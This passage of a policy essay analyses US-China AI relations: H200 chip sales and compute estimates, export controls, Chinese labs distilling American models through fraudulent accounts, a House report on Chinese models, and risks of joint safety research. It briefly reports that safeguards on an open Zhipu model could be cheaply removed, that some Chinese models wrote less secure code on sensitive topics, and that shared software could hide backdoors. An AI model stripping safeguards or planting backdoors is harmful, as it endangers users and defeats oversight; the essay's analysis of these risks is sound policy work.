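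The timing also points to an ordinary trade concession. The policy followed trade negotiations and came months before the two governments held their first AI dialogue under Trump. The United States got money in return for the chips. If officials applied the 25 percent tariff to the full sale price, the $2.4 billion of sales would have raised about $600 million.

Because no one asked for safety measures in return for the H200s, the sales don't show how much Chinese labs would do for safety in exchange for chips. They are still evidence of how much computing power such an offer might add and how the Chinese government responds when chips are offered.

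### How much compute China gained

AsiaOne reports that several major Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. The total would be about 30,000 to 50,000 chips if "several" means three to five companies, or about 100,000 if all ten approved buyers received that many.

Nvidia's revenue gives a rough check on the number of chips delivered. The company hasn't published the H200's price, but Epoch AI puts the much faster B300 at roughly $40,000. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 60,000 chips, or 96,000 at an assumed $25,000. Some of the chips may never have left Hong Kong, so 30,000 to 100,000 delivered seems reasonable.

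The reported stockpile is harder to reconcile with the revenue. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion, each would have cost just $4,000. Perhaps the stockpile is smaller than Reuters' sources believe, or Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of it as sold.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is the best comparison for Chinese supply. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images of its cooling equipment, which indicate how much power the buildings can handle, and sales records, which indicate which chips fill them. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre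 in the world, has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times as many.

| H200 chips | Time Huawei needs to make as much compute, at its 2026 rate | Compared with Horinger | Compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (three companies with 10,000 each) | 2 weeks | 0.4 times | 3 percent |
| 100,000 (ten companies with 10,000 each) | 6 weeks | 1.2 times | 9 percent |
| 200,000 (Beijing's reported ceiling) | 12 weeks | 2.5 times | 18 percent |
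| 600,000 (the reported Hong Kong stockpile) | 35 weeks | 7.4 times | 53 percent |

The delivered chips gave China about as much compute as Huawei makes in two to six weeks. Nvidia ships that much in less than two days, based on Epoch AI's forecast that it will ship 23 million H100-equivalents this year. At equal efficiency, Colossus 2 could finish the 90-day training run described earlier in about 19 hours.

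These comparisons have wide margins of error. Cottier and Bye give a 90 percent range for Horinger of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so 100,000 H200s could equal anywhere from 0.7 to 2.8 Horingers. The unit also overstates the performance of Huawei's chips relative to Nvidia's, because it measures theoretical speed. Nvidia's software is more mature, so its chips spend less time idle. Huawei might therefore need more than six weeks to replace 100,000 H200s.

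China has other ways to get compute, so selling it chips adds less than it otherwise would. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of around 2 million. On that basis, the H200s added between 1.5 and 5 percent. Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres. The Russian trade site ServerNews (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also reportedly ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow.

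The gain was therefore small for the country as a whole. It could still matter to the companies that got the chips, because 10,000 H200s linked by a fast network are more useful for training than the same computing power scattered among smugglers' customers. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate how many months this would take off the American lead.

If Beijing let in all 600,000 chips in the stockpile, China's total compute would rise by nearly a third from its level at the end of 2025.

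### Dependence or acceleration?

Huang made the best-known case for selling. In April, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". The argument is partly about software. Developers who use Nvidia's chips write code for its CUDA software, and switching to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of it. If Chinese labs stay with Nvidia, Huawei gets less help from customers in fixing its own software, and Washington keeps a supply it can threaten to cut off.

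Chinese developers seem to prefer American chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that developers will favour Western chips for training for at least the next few years. But it also predicts that they will train on Chinese chips, at a higher cost, when they can't get Western ones. If America carried out a threat to cut off supplies, it would therefore hurt these developers but not stop them from training models.

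H200 sales are also unlikely to be taking business from Huawei at the moment. In September the company shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeded its supply, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. According to Epoch AI, the main limit on Huawei's production is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. When ByteDance buys an H200, Huawei can sell its own chip to another Chinese buyer, so China ends up with both.

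That weakens both Huang's argument and the common objection that export controls hand Huawei a market, because Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. The dependence argument looks stronger over a longer period, once memory is less scarce and Huawei has to compete for developers.

Critics of the sales think they speed up China's AI development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers the effect of exporting 3 million H200s from the United States in 2026. China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. It could then build some of the world's largest AI data centres, and its labs could close the gap with the leading American models. The arithmetic is plausible, since 3 million H200s would match more than three years of Huawei's output at this year's rate. But that is at least 30 times the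 number of chips that seem to have been delivered.

Both arguments depend on how many chips are sold. A few chips do little to speed up Chinese labs, but they also don't make those labs dependent on American hardware. To create that dependence, Nvidia would have to sell enough chips to cause the acceleration that critics fear.

### What Beijing's refusals show

Chinese officials evidently take the risk of dependence seriously. They reserved American chips for training, where the software for Chinese chips is a handicap, and steered companies towards Chinese processors for other work. This fits the policy that *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (Chan, 2026) describes, of seeking strength at every level of the industry, from chips to applications. American sellers can't easily make China dependent on their chips while its government is guarding against it.

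Despite the refusals, the chips are useful and Chinese companies want them, but their government is holding the companies back. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

Critics who think Beijing would do anything to catch up can't easily explain why it didn't let in all 600,000 chips. Beijing may value independence more than the extra compute, or it may have felt able to refuse because its companies can rent and smuggle chips anyway. It may also have hoped for an offer of Blackwell chips. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and more than one could be.

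Whatever the reason, the refusals make H200s harder to use as an inducement. The labs might accept safety conditions to get the chips, but their government decides whether the chips come in, and it has been turning them away even without such conditions. A more tempting offer would probably have to include Blackwells. Sellers in China were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server, over three times the price of an H200 server. But Blackwells would also add far more to Chinese capability.

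### Are export controls a safety measure?

Some people in AI safety see chip controls as safety policy in their own right, so for them, selling chips in exchange for safety commitments would defeat the purpose. The essay *Export Controls Are AI Safety* defends this view against the researcher Zilan Qian, who argued in an earlier post that people should stop describing the controls as safety policy.

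Qian worries that labeling export controls "safety" harms relations with Chinese researchers. Some Americans who work on the controls have shared that work with Chinese nationals or assumed that they support it. People in China see the controls as an attempt to hold their country back. If Americans call that "safety", Chinese developers have reason to distrust everything else with that label, including advice they might otherwise have taken.

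Supporters of the controls accept most of these observations but not the conclusion. They argue that existential risk grows as powerful AI spreads to more developers, and that controls slow the spread. But even if controls reduce risk, they can be unfair to China, because they also determine who keeps the technology. People who agree that only a few should have it will still disagree about which ones.

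The reply also argues that the United States can restrict chips and still cooperate on safety, just as countries oppose the spread of nuclear weapons but help each other with reactor safety. It helps if different organisations do the two jobs. The US government and the research institute RAND can work on controls, while groups such as METR, which tests AI models, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, talk to Chinese developers. Some of that engagement has succeeded with the controls in place, and Chinese companies have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe.

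Events since 2022 partly support both sides. Despite the controls, Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and the two governments agreed to a regular AI dialogue this year. But the Chinese complaints about the controls in Geneva in 2024 are the kind of damage Qian describes. The controls seem to make safety talks harder but not impossible.

Whether they reduce risk depends on what a lab would do with the chips. Fewer chips mean fewer and smaller training runs. But a lab that can't serve many customers itself may have more reason to publish its weights and let others run the model, and nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. A lab with plenty of chips might be both more capable and easier to hold responsible. The reply concedes that limits on Chinese frontier models hamper engagement without an obvious safety benefit, because the frontier models of the time seemed well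 short of dangerous. That concession is harder to defend now, given what GLM-5.3 can do with a list of Firefox security fixes.

### Should anyone trade chips for safety promises?

Sheehan and most other proponents of safety cooperation reject the trade. Its supporters can argue that chips are among the few things valuable enough to change a lab's behaviour, and that China will eventually make good chips of its own, so the United States may as well get something for American chips while China still wants them. Epoch AI's forecast weakens the second argument. It expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, which gives the United States little reason to sell soon.

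The practical difficulty is that a chip works for years after delivery, while a lab can drop a safety commitment the day after the last shipment arrives. Delivering in small batches would let the supplier stop if the lab broke its commitment, but the lab could still use the chips it already had to train the model it had promised to test.

A lab would have reason for doubt too. It needs a licence from Washington, permission from Beijing and a willing seller to get its chips. In 2026 Washington agreed, Beijing mostly refused, and Nvidia then stopped shipping without explanation. A lab would have been foolish to delay a model in the expectation of getting H200s.

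The sales have also set an awkward precedent, because the ten approved buyers could get H200s just by paying for them. If they were later offered the same chips in return for outside testing, the testing would look to them like an added condition.

Renting out compute avoids some of these problems. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* suggests that the United States stop all chip sales to China but give Chinese companies broad access to chips in the cloud, with monitoring for dangerous work. Rented compute is a better inducement than hardware because the owner of the chips could cut off a lab that broke its promises. The essay admits that Chinese companies or their government might find the monitoring condescending. A lab would also have to let a foreign company watch some of its most valuable research. The American rules of November 2026 on remote access are now another obstacle.

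## Access to American models and Western customers

Access to an AI model sold over the internet resembles rented compute, because the seller can end it. A Chinese lab with an account receives the model's answers but not the model itself. Western companies also build products on Chinese models, and Chinese labs want more foreign users. An American offer could therefore give a lab better models to use or more customers for its own models.

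### What a lab gains from an American model

Much of the work in an AI lab is programming. Engineers write the software that prepares training data, runs experiments and serves models to users. If an American model does some of that work faster or better, the lab's research speeds up. The lab also gains some compute, because the American model runs on someone else's chips and leaves the lab's own free for other work.

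The lab gains less than the full benefit of using an American model, since it could use a Chinese one instead. The best Chinese models are only months behind, but ByteDance's spending suggests that the difference is more than slight. *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, mostly to use OpenAI's models. Since ByteDance makes capable models of its own, it would hardly pay so much unless OpenAI's were noticeably better at some jobs or ByteDance lacked the chips to run its own.

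A lab can also use an American model for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model's answers serve as worked examples, so the lab can skip some of the expensive trial and error that produced them. Distillation can help a lab nearly catch up with the stronger model in the areas the examples cover, but it is much less useful for overtaking it.

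### The accusations of 2026

On February 23, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude on an "industrial" scale. The labs held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The exchanges broke the company's terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

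Those figures work out at roughly 670 exchanges per account. If the average answer ran to 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the labs collected about 16 billion tokens. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so this would be well under 1 percent of a full training set. The amount of text is a poor guide to its value, though, because labs use worked answers mainly to teach particular skills in the later stages of training, which require far less text.

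OpenAI, Google and xAI have also reported distillation, as America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* notes. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation in a joint advisory. The Next Web reported that the six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). In October, DeepSeek and Moonshot were reported to have trained new models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If they did, months of public accusations had not deterred them.

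In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They have a point, since American labs distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Anthropic itself calls the technique "widely used and legitimate". Fortune (2026) also found the line between misconduct and normal industry practice blurry. The fraudulent accounts are harder to defend, because a lab that signs up thousands of times under false identities presumably knows that the seller would refuse it under its own name.

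People disagree about how much of China's AI progress is due to distillation. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China are closer to the official's view. They concluded in November that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

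The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has emphasised other causes. It thinks China's open models let Chinese developers build on one another's work and stay close to the frontier with limited compute. The News' *China’s open source dominance threatens US AI lead* reports that the commission also thinks data from Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots improves the models further.

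For now, distillation seems more likely to be one factor among several. American developers of open-weight models could collect the same answers from American models at least as easily, although they would risk a lawsuit, and their best model still trails the best Chinese one. A lab evidently needs skilled researchers and a good model of its own before distillation can take it near the frontier. To settle the question, a lab would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers and publish the difference.

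### Anthropic's ban and Microsoft's sales

Anthropic did not sell to customers in China before 2025, but a Chinese company could buy Claude through a subsidiary elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic closed that route by banning any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it doesn't serve, wherever the customer operates. A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore therefore can't buy Claude. Anthropic argued that Beijing could compel such companies to share data or help its intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to advance their own AI, including through distillation.

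The ban depends on who owns a lab, regardless of the lab's conduct, so whatever its effect on American security, it gives Chinese labs no reason to be more careful. A Chinese lab that had outsiders test every model and published the results would be barred just like a lab that tested nothing.

Microsoft has taken almost the opposite approach. OpenAI blocks most Chinese companies, but Microsoft has the right to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and sets its own policy on China. ByteDance, Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent all buy models there. Azure's AI revenue in China nearly tripled in the year to June 2025, according to Bianews' *微软在中国拓展AI业务* (2026), which cites Bloomberg's account of an internal sales meeting.

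On November 18, The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported that ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend about $500 million more on Azure, again mostly for OpenAI's models. *字节跳动拟追加5亿美元微软云服务合同* (吕, 2026) reported that the deal was still incomplete a day later and that Microsoft believed ByteDance used the models mainly for tasks such as software development.

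According to *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026), OpenAI had complained to Microsoft in recent months that Chinese companies were distilling its models. The Information did not accuse ByteDance of doing so, but a purchase this large would be hard to police. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, $500 million buys 50 trillion tokens. ByteDance could collect as much training text as the three labs might have taken from Claude by using one in every 3,000 of those tokens.

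Within hours, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, said Microsoft should not sell AI tools to ByteDance while holding important Pentagon contracts. The committee asked the company for a bipartisan briefing, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026).

Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft is using access to its models as an inducement. Anthropic offers Chinese labs no access however they behave, and none of the accounts of Microsoft's talks mentions a safety condition. As with the H200 chips, ByteDance seems to be offering only money in return, and it has little reason to agree to outside testing as a condition of buying from one American seller when another will serve it without that condition.

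### What a lab gains from Western customers

Revenue from foreign customers helps a lab buy chips and hire researchers. If those customers use a model on the lab's own servers, the lab can also see what they ask for and where the model fails. Other developers write software that works with the model, adapt it to new tasks and publish what they learn, which makes the next customer more likely to choose the same family of models.

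A lab can attract these developers even if it gives its model away, and Chinese labs have attracted many. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the past year on the largest website for sharing open models, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report. The three most popular models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers pay to use many companies' models, were also Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

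Free downloads bring developers much less money and feedback. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and told the House committees that it had never paid a Chinese developer. If Airbnb stopped using Qwen, Alibaba would lose a well-known user but no payments from Airbnb.

Access to Western customers is a weak reward for safer conduct if a lab publishes its weights, because it already has Western users without having agreed to anything in return. A Western government could still offer the lab new paid business, such as public contracts, or promise not to ban its models. The promise might be worth more, but only if the lab believed that a ban was likely and that good conduct would prevent it.

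### The House report on Chinese models

A ban became a more serious possibility on November 20, when the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China published their joint report. Their inquiry began in April with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, and they added DoorDash in July. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) describes the first letters, which asked the companies how they had chosen their models and what they had said to the Chinese developers. The committees drew on the companies' answers and documents, classified briefings, published research, and closed meetings with agencies, businesses and academics.

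They call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", and the cases don't show how common such use is. They do show what it looks like:

- At Airbnb, one Qwen model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers.
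- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

The committees drew five conclusions. Chinese models are already common in American products but hard to trace, because downloading one requires no contract or payment. American developers offer no open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones on price, flexibility and quality together. Distillation accounts for much of China's progress, and American companies also sell Chinese labs training data. (The committees cite a Forbes report that these sales bring in about $500 million a year, as much as the proposed ByteDance deal.) Beijing supports free models to make foreigners dependent on them, and the labs have begun to charge. Finally, the risks are growing as the models become more capable.

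The evidence for that last conclusion is varied. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. As released, Zhipu's newest model refused about 95 percent of dangerous requests, but spending an estimated $4,400 could cut that to between 3 and 6 percent. Hackers who broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn reportedly used a Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The committees also found a July tender from the Chinese military for a cyber training facility that had to include DeepSeek, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

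The committees' 12 recommendations would build up American alternatives and restrict Chinese models in sensitive places. They want the government to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing power. They would keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver. Companies would list the models inside their products in an "AI bill of materials", and the government would test Chinese models systematically. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, supported the report in Smalley (2026), *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*. He expects companies and utilities to keep ignoring security to cut costs.

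The committees compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. The best reply comes from the committees' own evidence, in which DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately and the hardest case within six months. A company that has downloaded a model can also keep using it even if the developer changes its terms or Beijing cuts off exports. It depends on the lab only for newer versions, and it can switch to another supplier when a better one appears.

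Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would also do nothing about some of the dangers in the report. The hackers in South Korea didn't need American companies like Airbnb to adopt Qwen, and the Chinese military can use DeepSeek whether or not American companies use it.

The committees have a stronger case on code security and tracing. Customers can't judge the risk of a model they don't know they are using, as happened with Cursor's users. Code with hidden flaws can also stay in a company's systems long after the company replaces the model that wrote it. The committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Their evidence supports requiring companies to disclose which models they use, and caution in critical infrastructure, more than it supports the comparison with Huawei.

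### Could access depend on safety tests?

The committees' proposals could form part of a system of conditional access, in which the government tested Chinese models and granted waivers to those that passed. This would give labs an incentive to act more safely. But the committees want only a narrow waiver, and they object to Chinese models partly because the developers "answer to Beijing", which no safety test would change.

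A condition would also have to require more than a test after release. Outsiders can already test any open-weight model without permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro and SaferAI did with GLM-5.2, so a lab gives up little by agreeing to such a test. It would give up more by handing the model to outside testers some weeks before release and keeping the weights private if the results were bad. The testers would also need to try the model with its safeguards removed, since users can remove them cheaply.

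American developers could set the same condition for access to their own models. A lab that accepted early testing might get an account in its own name, with a high usage limit and monitoring for distillation, as far as export rules on cloud services allowed. But a lab that already gets what it needs from fake accounts, or from Azure, would have little reason to agree. The offer would become attractive only if American companies got better at detecting fraud and all sellers of leading models set similar conditions.

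| Kind of access | Does the lab already have it? | What the lab keeps if access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts for American models | ByteDance, Tencent and others buy OpenAI's models from Microsoft; some labs allegedly use fake accounts | Software written with the models, and any answers collected for distillation |
| Western users who download its models free | Yes, on a large scale | Copies already in use, and the tools that developers have built around them |
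| Western customers who pay for licences or hosted models | Partly, and labs are starting to charge more | Past revenue and feedback |
| Public contracts | The House committees want to bar them, with a narrow waiver | Past revenue |

### Could anyone withdraw it?

Microsoft could end ByteDance's access to OpenAI's models in a day. It might be reluctant, since ByteDance has generally been its largest AI customer in recent years. The money is not decisive for a company of Microsoft's size. Its president told American lawmakers that China brought in about 1.5 percent of the company's revenue in 2024. Still, a seller has a reason to be lenient when judging whether its own customer has broken a safety promise, so an outside body would be a better judge.

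Even a quick cut-off would have limited effect. ByteDance would keep all the software its engineers had written with the models' help. A lab could also regain access through fake accounts, and Anthropic's experience suggests this is possible on a large scale even when the seller bans Chinese customers outright.

Cutting Chinese labs off from Western customers would be even harder. Nobody can recall published weights, and a developer can rename or modify a model and put it inside another product. Anysphere's customers didn't know they were using Moonshot's technology, so they couldn't have boycotted Moonshot. The Trump administration is considering a rule that would make American companies publicly disclose which Chinese models they use, according to The Jerusalem Post. That would make a later ban easier to enforce, at least among companies that obey the disclosure rule. But where a lab earns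 nothing from the users it loses, a ban would mostly hurt American businesses, which would have to find and pay for replacements.

The threat of losing Western business becomes stronger as Chinese labs start to charge for their models. If a lab earns a large part of its income from Western licences and hosted models, customers or governments can hurt it by stopping future payments. The threat would be strongest if that income came from a model whose weights the lab had never published.

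A Chinese lab can better prevent misuse of its model by keeping the weights private and answering customers' requests from its own servers, but customers' data is safer if an American company downloads the weights and runs them in the United States, as Airbnb does. A lab could in principle achieve both by licensing an unpublished model to an American cloud company, much as Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. The lab would earn money from each use, and the cloud company could stop serving the model if the lab broke a safety commitment. But the lab would have to trust a foreign company with its most valuable asset and give up the free downloads that made its models popular.

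## Joint research and the sharing of safety methods

American and Chinese scientists were working together on AI long before anyone proposed joint research as an inducement. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that researchers in these two countries collaborate more than those in any other pair. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common country for Americans' foreign co-authors and remained so through 2022, the last year with complete data. But Americans wrote a large majority of their safety papers without foreign co-authors.

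Much of this contact is academic, and the results are public. An exchange would count as an inducement only if it offered a Chinese lab something beyond those results, such as private discussions of test methods or time on shared computers. Daniel Castro of ITIF, a technology policy think tank, has proposed joint research, incident reporting and red-team testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. He thinks the two countries can do all of this under different laws.

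The most ambitious proposal, from *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), is to merge a leading lab from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a joint frontier lab. The lab would build one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, and the two countries would split the compute for running the models roughly equally. Goldstein and Salib would even welcome leaks of ideas between the researchers. The United States has far more compute, so the equal split alone makes the plan hard to imagine.

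### Why safety methods are often dual-use

Officials call a technology dual-use when it has both civilian and military uses. In AI safety, people also use the term for methods that make a model more capable as well as safer. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

A developer starts by having a model write several answers to the same request and asking people which they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts those preferences. In the usual version, if two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

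1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73 percent. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Safety researchers helped develop training with human feedback, which became one of the things that made chatbots worth using. It teaches a language model to give the kinds of answers people prefer, so the same procedure can teach it to refuse dangerous requests and to answer clearly and correctly. Before this training, a model continues whatever text it receives, and may respond to a question with more questions. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

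RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that human feedback can teach a model Communist Party ideology as easily as freedom and equality. Other safety work can indirectly make models more capable. A lab can use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack better. Interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, has occasionally inspired more efficient model designs. Such designs would be especially useful to Chinese labs, which are short of chips.

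RAND also worries that sharing safety methods, the "seatbelts and brakes" of AI, would let Chinese organisations move faster. An army is more likely to put an AI model in a weapon if the model seems reliable, even if it is only slightly safer than before. Stafford and colleagues found the same danger in their model of an AI race.

How much a Chinese lab gains also depends on what it already knows. Chinese researchers have worked with human feedback for years, so an American who explained the basic method today would give away nothing. The work Bucknall and colleagues cite on the method's mixed effects is by Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most American techniques eventually, but thinks a delay of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up.

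### Four risks and four kinds of research

Bucknall and colleagues, who include Singer and Trager, identify four risks in joint safety research. It could advance the world's most capable models and their dangerous abilities. It could help a rival more than it helps the side sharing its work, which is the risk critics usually mean. It could expose secrets outside AI. For example, studying how AI might attack a power grid requires knowing the grid's weak points. It could also let a hostile partner do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in jointly written software.

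They consider these risks in four areas of research. Verification mechanisms are technical ways to check claims, such as how much compute a developer says it used in a training run. Protocols are written procedures, including safety frameworks and common rules for reporting AI incidents. Infrastructure means shared software and computers for safety research. Evaluations measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

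| Area | Advancing the frontier | Helping the rival more | Exposing secrets | Giving an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely, though some methods could reveal unknown properties of a model | Avoidable if both sides check only claims they already know about | A real concern, since inspectors could learn about hardware and security systems | A hidden flaw could let one side fake compliance |
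| Protocols | Very unlikely | Minimal | Low, unless the protocol is very detailed | No access to AI systems, but states can bend standards to their own advantage |
| Infrastructure | Possible, since general tools speed up all research | Limited, because both sides get the same tools | Low for testing software, higher for anything built on national systems | Considerable, through misuse of shared compute or hidden backdoors |
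| Evaluations | Mostly indirect, as developers compete for higher scores | Serious if partners share ways to get a model's best performance | Serious for hacking and weapons, slight for bias | Slight for shared test questions, greater for joint tests of actual models |

One paper on cooperation between rivals concludes that verification and protocols are the easier areas to work on together. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Verification confirms a fact about a model without improving the model, so a method for proving how much compute went into one training run does not improve the next run. The paper compares verification to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

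Sharing evaluation methods looks riskier because the techniques testers use to improve a model's performance are also useful outside testing. When researchers told language models to "think step by step", the models did much better on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their systems.

This ranking depends on how much weight each risk gets. Verification does badly on two of the four risks, and looks suitable mainly if helping a rival improve its AI is worse than exposing secrets, or if engineers can prevent the exposure. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools openly and paying people to find flaws in them. This might protect against backdoors, but it would not reassure an official who doesn't want foreign inspectors in a data centre.

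They also leave the benefits of each area for others to study, which may make protocols look better than they are. A document that contains nothing new to either side is safe to share, but it may not change what anyone does, as Zhipu's record since signing the Seoul commitments suggests. Evaluations could do more for safety, because a lab can't act on a dangerous ability it can't detect, whatever its framework requires.

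Their argument about infrastructure is less convincing. They say shared systems are unlikely to give a rival a large undetected advantage, because each side can see how the other uses them. That may be true of a jointly run computing cluster, but a lab can copy software and use it in private.

A project's specific topic may matter more than its research area. Testing a model for bias and testing its ability to design a virus are both evaluations, but only the virus testing is hard to share with a rival.

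### Locks for nuclear weapons

Supporters of safety exchanges often cite the permissive action link, an electronic lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone enters the right code. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on a history by Jeffrey Ding, explain that both countries could see the benefit of preventing an accidental war. The early locks were also simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

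The Soviet Union gained ideas for controlling its weapons better, but the locks didn't make those weapons more powerful. How much safer the disclosure made the United States is harder to judge, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to prevent unauthorised launches and might have developed similar locks anyway. But the United States lost so little by the disclosure that even a small reduction in risk would have justified it.

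The United States was less willing to help China. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, became the first Westerner to visit the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links. He took the request back to Washington, but Department of Energy officials refused it, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). The treaty dates from 1968, so it had not been an obstacle when the United States helped the Soviet Union.

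China seems to have needed the help. Siegfried Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, and his colleagues concluded in 1994 that China had designed its weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The weapons apparently lacked "one-point safety", which prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off by accident at a single point. Hecker's team also thought that Russia might already have helped China with locks. If so, the American refusal hadn't kept the technology from China, and the United States had lost a chance to learn how China controlled its arsenal.

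RAND thinks the lack of earlier contact between American and Chinese experts made cooperation harder, and sees this as a reason to start talking about AI now. It also describes a case in which American officials had a better reason to refuse cooperation. They feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to launch readiness if it had better control over them.

A few AI safety measures resemble these locks because they are separate from the model's abilities. One example is protecting a model's weights from theft, although this would be useless to a lab that publishes them. RLHF is a poor comparison because it changes how well the model works.

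### The nuclear laboratories

The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s lasted longer and covered more than the disclosure of locks. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Hecker wanted to know whether China's nuclear material was secure. In March 1994 he visited the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing, a civilian research centre, and found its safety and security practices "lax or non-existent". That October he took four colleagues to the headquarters of the Chinese weapons programme in Mianyang. Their hosts conducted a nuclear test that week, though Hecker didn't know it at the time.

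Hecker hoped for wide cooperation that would start with basic science and eventually include the safety of nuclear weapons. But the State Department limited it to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and officials from six agencies oversaw the contacts. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for guarding and tracking nuclear material.

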